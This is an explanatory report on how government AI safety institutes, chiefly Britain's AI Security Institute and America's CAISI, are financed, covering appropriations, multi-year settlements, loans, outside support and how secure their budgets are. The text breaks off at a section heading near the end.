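# How publicly funded AI safety institutes are financed and whether their funding can become domestic

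## What an AI safety institute is and what counts as domestic funding

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models and supports research on their risks. Some now go by other names, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes give governments technical staff who can examine the most capable AI systems, so that governments don't have to rely entirely on developers' accounts. This work requires salaries, computers and access to the models, which may come from national budgets, foreign governments, philanthropies or AI companies. Whether an institute's funding is domestic, or could become so, depends on which of these sources count as domestic.

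### Origins and functions

The British and American governments announced the first two institutes at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain's grew out of a taskforce on frontier models (the most capable at the time) that the government had set up earlier that year. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of institutes, whose members planned to meet for the first time in San Francisco that November.

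The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The members have since agreed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said its centre would use the network to advocate for American interests as well as for sound measurement.

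Most of the institutes set out to do similar things. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a Microsoft-supported report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reviews the institutes' public statements and lists nine functions. Most members of the network planned to perform seven: research, building evaluation tools, testing AI systems, writing guidelines, publishing results, convening experts and promoting guidelines abroad. The other two were encouraging innovation and investigating breaches of the law. Only the European Union's AI Office had the job of investigating.

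The institutes belong to very different kinds of organisation. South Korea placed its institute in a government-funded research organisation, Singapore used a university centre, and Japan chose its Information-technology Promotion Agency. An institute can also change hosts, as Britain's did in July 2026, when the government broke up the science department that had housed the institute and moved it to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

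### Which institutes can compel companies

Most institutes cannot compel companies to do anything. The exception is the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. It can request information from model providers and impose sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that this role and the office's wide remit make it an outlier that should perhaps leave safety testing to another body. But the office evaluates advanced models with public money, so it belongs in an account of how governments pay for such work.

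Britain's institute tests models before release with developers' voluntary agreement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British oversight. Australia has copied Britain's voluntary approach, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

Events in autumn 2026 showed that a voluntary arrangement offers little protection. Politico reported in September that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express), but the institute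 wrote in September that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

A bill before Parliament may change the position, though commentators disagree about how far. Miller's *Cyber security* describes the bill's AI clause as letting the government gather information after an incident in which someone lost oversight or control of an AI agent. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes what appears to be the same clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has separately sought amendments on statutory powers for the institute. The government had not yet passed the bill at the start of December 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's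 *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

Legal powers directly affect funding. A government needs a law before it can charge developers for oversight. An institute without a legal right of access depends on companies to grant it, because however large its budget, it cannot buy that access from anyone else.

### What the institutes spend on

Governments find specialist salaries the hardest cost to meet, because AI companies compete for the same few people and can pay more. Britain's institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near these specialists, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing top technical talent into government for less than the private sector pays. In late 2024, CSIS found that the more established institutes employed about 20 to 30 people each, most of them technical experts.

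Computing is a second large need, since evaluators must run a model many times under varied conditions to learn what it can do. Governments sometimes share the equipment. For example, an early agreement between Britain and Canada covered computing for safety research. The French institute's advice to evaluators with limited resources treats computing as scarce, along with time, access and expertise. It recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only where a signal appears.

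Some tests involve national security, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Only government bodies authorized to handle sensitive information may run some of these tests, so they need secure premises and systems, and protected channels if they share findings with other countries.

Institutes may also fund outside research. Britain's institute runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund for research on making AI systems act as their designers intend. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at over £27 million for about 60 projects, with £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and an Australian government department, among others. A single grant programme can therefore combine public, foreign and company money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri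 warn the British institute against becoming a research funder, arguing that this would overstretch its technical staff.

Access to models is the least visible cost, because developers generally provide it free. A company may let testers only send questions to the finished product, or it may also let them examine the model's internal workings or try a version from before the final training that shapes its behaviour. *AI Safety Institutes* argues that thorough evaluation may need more than the ability to send questions. Because free access need not appear in an institute's accounts, its budget can look entirely public even though its work depends on the goodwill of private companies.

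### Two meanings of "domestic"

The word "domestic" blurs two distinctions, one between national and foreign money and the other between public and private money. A London foundation's gift to Britain's institute is national but private, while an aid ministry's funding for an institute in another country is public but foreign. Counting all national money as domestic would include the gift, and counting all public money as domestic would include the aid.

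In this report, domestic public funding means money that a state raises and allocates itself. It includes compulsory charges on companies and excludes foreign aid and voluntary gifts. Outside support means money, goods or services that an institute receives from foreign governments, philanthropies or companies that are free to stop providing it.

| Source of money | National or foreign | Public or private payer | Can the payer refuse? | Classification |
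|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary appropriation | National | Public | Parliament decides each time | Domestic public funding |
| Foreign aid grant | Foreign | Public | Yes | Outside support |
| Gift from a home-based foundation | National | Private | Yes | Outside support |
| Compulsory fee on a home-based company | National | Private | No | Domestic public funding |

The fee is the case most open to dispute, since a private company pays it. It counts as domestic public funding because the state imposes the charge by law and decides where the proceeds go. A voluntary donation of the same amount from the same company would be outside support. The location of the company's headquarters matters little. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British fee on frontier developers would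 therefore fall largely on foreign companies, but the British state would still be raising the money.

Domestic funding can be insecure. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations judged the American institute's position weak because Congress controlled its funding and decided it each year. A five-year foundation grant could easily last longer than money approved annually. When funding becomes domestic, a government and legislature answerable to voters decide on it, instead of a donor with its own priorities.

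The British and American institutes already get their core funding from national budgets. It is unclear whether their governments could also pay for, or secure by law, what outsiders now provide, and whether they could commit funding for longer. An institute that started on foreign or private money would have a harder task because it would have to replace its core funding.

### Budget terms

An appropriation is a legislature's decision to let a public body spend a stated sum in a stated period. For example, Congress appropriates money to NIST for a year, and CAISI receives a share of it.

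Under a multi-year settlement, a finance ministry allocates money to a department for several years ahead. Britain's Treasury does this in a spending review, so a department knows how much money it can plan on before Parliament has approved each year's spending.

In-kind support is goods or services, such as model access, computing credits or staff, instead of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The initiative is separate from the AI Security Institute.

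In co-financing, an outside funder and a government each pay a set share of the same cost. For example, a foundation might pay 60 per cent of a testing team's salaries and the host ministry 40 per cent. A fund to which many contributors pledge whatever they choose is a looser arrangement, because no government has committed to a share that could later rise.

In a handover, a government takes over a programme's costs, and often its staff and management, from an outside funder. In the last example, the foundation's handover would be complete when the ministry put the whole team on its own payroll.

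### Announced, allotted and spent

An announced budget is a sum a government has publicly promised or asked its legislature to approve. An allotted budget is a sum an institute is formally permitted to spend in a stated period. Money spent is what the institute paid out, which is known only once its accounts are drawn up. The three can differ widely because legislatures can refuse requests, and new bodies often hire more slowly than planned and underspend.

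In October 2026, four days before the annual budget, the British government announced an additional £120 million for its institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the sum without saying how many years it covered, so a yearly figure can't be derived from it. For another part of the same package, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised £10 million per year for work on how AI will reshape jobs, while techUK listed £23 million for an AI Economics Institute. These may well be the same money, given as a yearly amount by the Treasury and as a total by techUK.

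A funding request can be similarly misleading if it is recorded as an institute's budget. The US administration's budget for fiscal year 2025 sought an increase of $47.7 million for its institute and for related AI research and standards, but a later comparison, Mint's *AI oversight*, still listed the institute's budget as $10 million a year.

Mint compared that yearly American sum with two British figures, an annual budget of about £66 million and £240 million received in 2025. At the exchange rate CSIS used in 2024, the British annual budget is about nine times the American sum. The £240 million is about 31 times the American sum, but it is not an annual figure.

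Older comparisons have the same fault. The Centre for Future Generations listed in one column a British sum of £100 million with funding "secured until 2030", an American sum for a single year, and set-up grants for the European Union and Singapore. It also reported that Canada's C$50 million covered five years, an average of C$10 million a year, whereas CSIS had found no period for the same pledge. The figures also differ in scope, since the European one, €46.5 million, was the initial budget of the whole AI Office, which must enforce a law as well as test models.

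## United Kingdom: a multi-year departmental budget

Britain funds its AI Security Institute from a government department's research budget. In 2025 the Treasury set the amount for four years, and in October 2026 it announced an increase. The institute can therefore plan further ahead than a body funded one year at a time. But no law guarantees the money, and Parliament does not vote on the institute's budget separately.

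### From the Treasury to the institute

The process starts with the Treasury's spending review, which covers every department. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set limits for day-to-day spending up to the financial year 2028/29 (April to March) and for capital investment up to 2029/30. The institute benefits from the longer period because the government counts research and development as capital, alongside assets that keep their value beyond the current year.

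The review produced a settlement for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the settlement included £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, of which £240 million would go to the institute.

In October 2025 DSIT published plans dividing its research budget among the bodies and programmes it paid for. The plans allocated the £240 million at £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). This was about 0.4 per cent of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for those years. DSIT described its figures as a guide, and planned to move money between years, reallocate underspends and cut investments that were not delivering what it expected.

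Parliament approves the budget one year at a time. In its Main Estimate for 2026/27, the annual request for money, DSIT (2026) asked for £15.2 billion of capital. It grouped spending on AI with broadband, broadcasting and regulators such as Ofcom, under a heading with £451 million of capital. An accompanying memorandum lists £60 million for the institute, but DSIT included that breakdown only as background for a committee of MPs and wrote that it was not a firm spending commitment. MPs therefore approve a large total, and ministers decide how much of it the institute receives.

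Towards the end of the financial year, the department presents Parliament with a Supplementary Estimate that revises the totals. It publishes its accounts the following summer.

### The institute's yearly budget

The institute's earliest funding is usually given as £100 million for the 2023 taskforce, the same sum that the Centre for Future Generations listed for Britain in 2024. This is a single total with no yearly breakdown, so comparing it with later budgets can't show whether funding rose or fell.

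Comparable yearly figures begin with 2025/26, for which DSIT allocated the institute £66 million (DSIT, 2025). By February 2026, DSIT had raised this to £69.0 million in its Supplementary Estimates memorandum (DSIT, 2026). The memorandum does not list the institute among the recipients of extra Treasury funding, so the additional £3.0 million presumably came from elsewhere in DSIT or from another department.

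The budget then fell to £60 million for 2026/27, 9 per cent less than the original budget for the year before and 13 per cent less than the revised one. DSIT attributed the fall to the Spending Review settlement. In a footnote to its October 2025 plans, DSIT wrote that the institute's funding "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations". DSIT was therefore not planning for the institute to grow, but it did not explain there how the institute could maintain its operations with less money. One-off costs in 2025/26 might account for the difference, though DSIT mentioned none.

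The institute's budget was the only one in the plans to stay the same in all four years. The budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, was due to rise by about 8 per cent between 2026/27 and 2029/30. That of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk projects, was due to grow from £220 million to £400 million, and DSIT promised to look for chances to give it more.

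A flat budget also loses value as prices rise. The table converts each year's £60 million into 2025/26 prices, first assuming inflation of 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's target, and then 3 per cent. These calculations are not forecasts, and they exclude the increase announced in October 2026.

| Financial year | Planned budget (£ million) | Value in 2025/26 prices at 2% inflation | Value in 2025/26 prices at 3% inflation |
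|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 (later 69.0) | 66 | 66 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |
| Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 240 | 228.5 | 223.0 |

Keeping the original £66 million at its full value for four years would have cost £264 million in 2025/26 prices. At 2 per cent inflation, the planned budgets fall £35.5 million short of that. The cut itself accounts for £24 million of the shortfall, and rising prices account for the rest. At 3 per cent inflation, the shortfall is £41 million. Against the revised £69.0 million, the shortfall is £47.5 million at 2 per cent inflation and £53 million at 3 per cent.

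By 2029/30, the institute would have had 16 to 19 per cent less purchasing power than its original 2025/26 budget gave it. The loss could have been larger in practice, because the institute competes for staff with AI companies, where pay may rise faster than general prices.

### Budgets and actual spending

DSIT's published figures make it hard to check what the institute has spent. DSIT recorded no research spending by the institute for 2024/25 because, it said, the institute was established at the start of 2025/26. Yet the government had announced the institute in November 2023, and DSIT had called the £66 million "continued investment". DSIT most likely gave the institute its own budget line in April 2025 and had previously counted its costs under another heading. If so, the 100 per cent increase that DSIT reported for 2025/26 reflects a change in bookkeeping.

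The institute's final budget for 2025/26 was £69.0 million, but the Main Estimate memorandum compares the next year's plans with that budget instead of with actual spending. DSIT (2026) reported in the performance overview of its annual accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and grown to over 100 technical staff, but gave no costs for this work. The final budget is therefore at most £690,000 per technical employee. That is far more than a civil service salary, so a large part of the money probably goes on computing, grants and other staff.

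A proper comparison may be possible in early 2027. The last Supplementary Estimates memorandum listed each research body's budget alongside its actual spending in the previous year. The next one would show the institute's spending for 2025/26 if officials keep the same format. The government's decision to break up DSIT in July 2026 may prevent this.

### The October 2026 increase

The £120 million announced in October 2026 equals half the institute's four-year allocation. The chancellor, John Healey, included it in the Budget later that month, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

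The money most likely covers 2027/28 to 2029/30, which would add £40 million a year to the institute's budget. The Treasury did not say which years it covers, but in the same announcement it spread £23 million for the AI Economics Institute over the next three years. Three full years also remained in the capital settlement, since more than half of 2026/27 had already passed. The table shows the institute's yearly budget under this assumption and three others, in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation.

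| Years over which the £120 million is spread evenly | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| 2027/28 only | 60 | 180 | 60 | 60 |

In each case the institute would receive £360 million over the four years, an average of £90 million a year, but the timing affects how it can use the money. A steady £100 million a year would let it hire permanent staff, whereas a budget that doubled for two years and then fell back would be better suited to equipment and short contracts. If the three-year assumption is right, the cut would have lasted only one year, and at 2 per cent annual inflation the 2029/30 budget would be worth about £92 million in 2025/26 prices, 40 per cent more than the original £66 million.

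It is also uncertain whether this money is new. The Treasury called it "additional". The trade association techUK described the Budget's funding for AI security as new, but noted that the government had repackaged existing money for quantum technology. Because techUK distinguished between the two, its description carries some weight, although it had lobbied for more funding for the institute and was pleased with the result.

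The money could be new to the institute without increasing total public spending on research, because ministers might have found it by cutting other programmes.

Parliament's budget papers should eventually show whether the Treasury increased DSIT's budget to fund the institute. When the Treasury gave DSIT extra money in 2025/26 to test AI in public services, DSIT listed the £40.5 million increase separately in its memorandum. This was slightly less than the £42 million announced because of an adjustment under the Barnett formula, which governs funding for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A similar entry for the institute would confirm an increase. If the money starts in 2027/28, that entry may not appear until spring 2027.

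The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Its work is similar to the institute's, so the two may compete for the same specialists and, later, the same funding.

### Support from other public budgets

The institute's own budget leaves out resources that other public bodies pay for, of which computing is probably the most valuable. The government's AI Research Resource provides supercomputers for AI research. DSIT managed the programme but placed its funding in UKRI's budget. The 2025 settlement provided for a twentyfold expansion of the resource's capacity. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in July 2025.

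For 2026/27, DSIT allocated £240 million within UKRI's budget to large-scale computing, as much as the institute was due to receive over four years. The institute's full cost to the taxpayer is unclear because the budget tables do not show how much of this computing it uses. If it uses a lot, its own budget considerably understates that cost.

In 2024 the institute set up a grant programme for research on systemic AI safety with two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported a total of £8.5 million, with £4 million for about 20 projects in the first phase. The partners were all British public bodies, whereas the later Alignment Project also draws on companies and a foreign government.

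The institute's connections within government also give it expertise and political support that it could not easily buy. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

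All of this is domestic public support, but the institute does not control it. If UKRI gave other users priority on its supercomputers, for example, the institute might have to pay for commercial computing out of an unchanged budget.

### How secure the money is

The institute has no statute of its own. It began as a directorate, an internal division of a department, and ministers can change its name, purpose and location without an Act of Parliament. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told a Commons committee in a letter that he had announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at a conference ten days earlier. He said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

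Later that year an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. A minister replied in a written answer, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. Statutory powers would not guarantee a budget, but they would create duties that the institute would need money to perform, and they would make it harder for ministers to close the institute quietly.

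A more formal status within government might not protect the institute much. An executive agency has its own management but is still part of a department, which can end its separate status by absorbing it. DSIT absorbed Building Digital UK, which extends broadband coverage, in November 2025 and the UK Space Agency in April 2026. Both kept their budget lines in DSIT's plans for 2026/27.

Ministers in the host department could cut the institute's budget fastest, because they can move money within the department during the year. The Treasury protects some budgets by requiring departments to get its permission before spending savings from them elsewhere. DSIT's list of protected budgets includes the government's investments in British AI companies but not the institute.

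Budgets within DSIT can change quickly. The Office for Life Sciences, another part of the department, had an initial research allocation of £129 million for 2025/26. By February 2026, DSIT had reduced this by 83 per cent, to £22.3 million. It transferred £43.1 million to the health department and to the Scottish and Welsh governments, and moved the rest to UKRI-managed programmes. The money continued to support research, but ministers could use the same powers to take money away from the institute, and Parliament would see the change only in a revised table months later.

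The Treasury could also cut the institute's funding before 2030 if the chancellor were under pressure to save money. The October 2026 increase came only 16 months after the Spending Review, which shows that the government is willing to change a multi-year settlement partway through. Parliament is less likely to make a cut, since MPs could reduce the institute's funding in the annual vote only by reducing a much larger total.

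The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 has added some uncertainty. Computer Weekly reported that members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to science and technology funding during the reorganisation. Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a change would take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that the institute could keep its momentum. The minister, Ruth Anderson, pointed to Kanishka Narayan's role as AI minister. In October the institute's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT.

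The institute's budget should move with it to the new host, but the formal spending documents may take time to reflect the change. When responsibility for government cyber security moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, DSIT updated the formal description of its spending in the Supplementary Estimate in February 2026. On the same timetable, the institute's transfer would appear in Parliament's papers in early 2027.

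The change of host could also affect the institute's chances of receiving extra money during the year. DSIT had a research budget of about £14 billion in 2026/27, so a small underspend elsewhere could easily have covered a few million pounds for the institute. The Cabinet Office has no research budget of that size. But the institute is now closer to the prime minister, whose support may help it more than a larger departmental budget would.

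The present settlement gives the institute no money after March 2030. The Treasury has set day-to-day budgets only to March 2029, so it will have to make new spending decisions before then, and it could revise the institute's 2029/30 allocation at the same time.

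## United States: a yearly appropriation inside a standards agency

CAISI has a much smaller budget than Britain's institute, and Congress decides it one year at a time. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, and at the start of December Congress had still not settled that year's budget.

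### From Congress to CAISI

Congress funds federal agencies through 12 annual appropriations acts. One covers the Commerce Department, including NIST, along with the Justice Department and several science agencies (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, 2026). NIST receives its money in three accounts, and CAISI's share comes from the largest, which pays for research and laboratories. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts NIST's laboratory funding for fiscal year 2026 at $843.9 million, excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress. CAISI's $10 million was about 1.2 per cent of this.

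Congress gives its instructions about CAISI in a joint explanatory statement, which House and Senate negotiators publish with the appropriations act to show how agencies should divide larger sums. Under the 2026 statement, reproduced in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST was to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for expanding the work through CAISI.

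Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI. NIST could have followed both instructions by spending $6 million on CAISI and $49 million on other AI research. People often overlook this. For example, in April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations sent Congress a letter asking for more money, which described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI (ARI, 2026). NIST does seem to have given the centre roughly the full amount, since its budget officials put CAISI's 2026 funding at $11.0 million.

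The explanatory statement does give Congress some control. Agencies must submit a spending plan within 45 days of the act and get the appropriations committees' approval before cutting or moving money from any programme the statement lists. On paper, this protects CAISI better than the British rules protect the AI Security Institute, whose host department can move money during the year and tell Parliament afterwards. But a rule against cuts does little to protect a programme with no minimum budget, because NIST could argue that spending less than $10 million on CAISI is not a cut.

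Late decisions also make planning harder. Congress approved the 2026 budget in January, more than three months into the fiscal year and after a record-breaking government shutdown. For 2025, it extended the previous year's funding for Commerce and the science agencies for the whole year instead of passing a regular appropriations act. CAISI's budget may therefore have stayed flat as much because Congress failed to agree on new budgets as because of any judgement about what the centre needs.

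### The budget for fiscal year 2027

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, describes an increase of $16.053 million, to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million for work that includes researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The administration also requested 34 new posts for AI work at NIST.

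NIST's budget officials gave a slightly different total, $28.0 million, possibly because they counted $0.947 million of adjustments to existing costs twice. The original $10 million, the adjustments and the $16.053 million increase add up to exactly $27 million. The officials started from $11.0 million, which appears to include the adjustments already, and added a rise of $17.0 million, which includes them again.

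The administration wanted CAISI to grow while the rest of NIST shrank. It proposed cutting NIST's total budget by 54 per cent, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. Much of the cut would come from dropping the projects that members of Congress had requested for 2026, but laboratory funding would also fall by 14 per cent. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. If Congress protects those programmes, it will have less money to expand CAISI.

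The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the budget in May by 32 votes to 28, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* gives NIST $1.3 billion, 29.6 per cent less than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its text on 12 November, and its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NIST $1.1 billion. The House total is higher, but it includes $274.6 million for members' projects. The House bill's laboratory funding, $725.4 million, is slightly below the administration's request.

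Neither committee's summary gives a figure for CAISI. The committees can still increase the centre's funding by setting aside a larger share of NIST's laboratory money for it, but under the House bill that would mean deeper cuts to NIST's other research.

NIST is operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September and that expires on 11 December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that by 30 November none of the 12 annual appropriations bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none. The deadline still stood on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

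Another stopgap is the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the annual bills, only about an extension to February or March (quoted in Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has prepared for an extension until 31 March.

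A stopgap funding bill generally holds agencies to the previous year's spending and excludes new programmes unless Congress agrees to exceptions. The White House sent Congress a 12-page list of the exceptions it wanted. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes requests for missile defence, warships, NASA's Moon programme, wildfires and disease surveillance, but mentions none for CAISI.

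Without an exception, CAISI could expect about $5 million for the six months to 31 March, half its usual annual budget. If Congress then approved the full $27 million, the centre would have another $22 million to spend in the second half of the year. It would have to hire very quickly or, if the act allowed, carry money into the following year. The $27 million would therefore do less for recruitment in 2027 than if Congress had approved it on time.

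### Authorisation and appropriation

Congress can also pass an authorisation, a law that establishes a programme and suggests how much to spend on it but provides no money. In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved an authorisation bill for CAISI, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. It would also rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text released by the House Science Committee (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish the centre within NIST.

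The bill's sponsor, Republican representative Jay Obernolte, considered $20 million too little for the work the centre would have to do. He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for a full House vote. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

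Transformer gives a procedural reason for keeping to $20 million. According to two people familiar with the discussions, a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Transformer reports that the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but Roll Call describes Obernolte offering one and then withdrawing it. The two reasons are compatible, because Obernolte may have lacked both a firm estimate and a way around the ceiling.

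In July Obernolte told a hearing that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, did not endorse that figure but agreed that CAISI could use more resources, chiefly because experts in testing AI can earn far more in the private sector.

Even if Congress passed the bill, the appropriations committees would still decide how much money CAISI received, whatever the authorised level. Congress can also fund a programme that has no authorising law of its own, as it has done with CAISI since 2024. The administration's request for 2027 is $7 million above the level in Obernolte's bill.

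An authorisation could still help CAISI in other ways. A commerce secretary can reorganise or abolish an office that exists only by administrative decision, but would find it much harder to close one that Congress has established in law. The authorised sum would also give supporters a figure to cite in each year's budget negotiations. And because the authorisation would last six years, potential recruits might be more confident that the centre would survive.

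The bill will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026), Zoe Lofgren is likely to lead the House Science Committee. Lofgren said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment, so a new version of the bill might authorise more money, though her committee does not control appropriations.

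Obernolte and the Democratic representative Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Transformer, it would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. But the draft would also override many state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed.

### Loans, gifts and payments from other agencies

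Besides its appropriation, CAISI has a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, according to Transformer. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs to help agencies update their technology. It brings the centre's funding for 2026 to about $15 million.

The loan is public money, but it is less useful than an appropriation of the same size because CAISI or NIST may have to repay it. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment in February 2024, and began prioritizing full repayment in May 2025, with possible exceptions for urgent cybersecurity and technology projects. Repaying the full $10 million would cost as much as CAISI's appropriation for one year.

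CAISI can't count on another such loan either. Congress gave the fund $5 million in 2026, half of CAISI's loan, and both chambers' committees propose the same amount for 2027.

Federal law also allows agencies to pay one another for work. The Defense Department, for example, could pay NIST to have CAISI test a model. This would be domestic public funding, but CAISI would depend on what other agencies chose to buy. Apart from the loan, the published budget figures show no money from other agencies going to CAISI.

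Private donors could contribute too, because the commerce secretary can legally accept gifts for the department's work. In 2024 members of both parties proposed a nonprofit foundation to raise money for NIST, like those that support the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Any gift to CAISI would be outside support, even if it passed through a foundation that Congress created. NIST's budget presentation and the House committee's briefing explain CAISI's funding without mentioning gifts, so any donations have probably been small.

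### Comparison with Britain

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets disagree, mainly because they use different figures for each. Transformer reports that Britain's institute has "almost six times" CAISI's funding, while the ratio is about nine using Mint's annual figures. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, close to the one CSIS used in 2024.

| British institute's annual budget | In dollars | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million appropriation | Multiple of $15 million, including the loan |
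|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26, original) | $85.8 million | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| £69.0 million (2025/26, revised) | $89.7 million | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| £60 million (2026/27, before the October increase) | $78.0 million | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| £90 million (four-year average with the increase) | $117.0 million | 11.7 | 7.8 |

Transformer's ratio matches the original British budget for 2025/26 divided by CAISI's $15 million. The choice of budgets matters more than the exchange rate. Leaving out the loan raises the ratio by half, whereas a five-cent change in the exchange rate would alter each ratio by about 4 per cent.

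The gap could widen or narrow. If Britain's institute receives £100 million a year from 2027/28, its budget will be 13 times CAISI's present appropriation. If Congress also grants the $27 million the administration requested, the ratio will fall to about five. With the $100 million Obernolte proposed, CAISI would still have less than the British institute.

The British and American institutes differ less in staff than in budget. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, so it has at most about 1.9 times as much money per employee.

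These comparisons also leave out the rest of NIST's AI work. Britain's £60 million is only about 1.4 times the $55 million that Congress required NIST to spend on AI in 2026. Much of NIST's AI work has a different purpose from CAISI's, but CAISI can use NIST's laboratories and measurement specialists without paying for them from its own $10 million. The British figure also leaves out the supercomputers that other public bodies fund.

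### Political control

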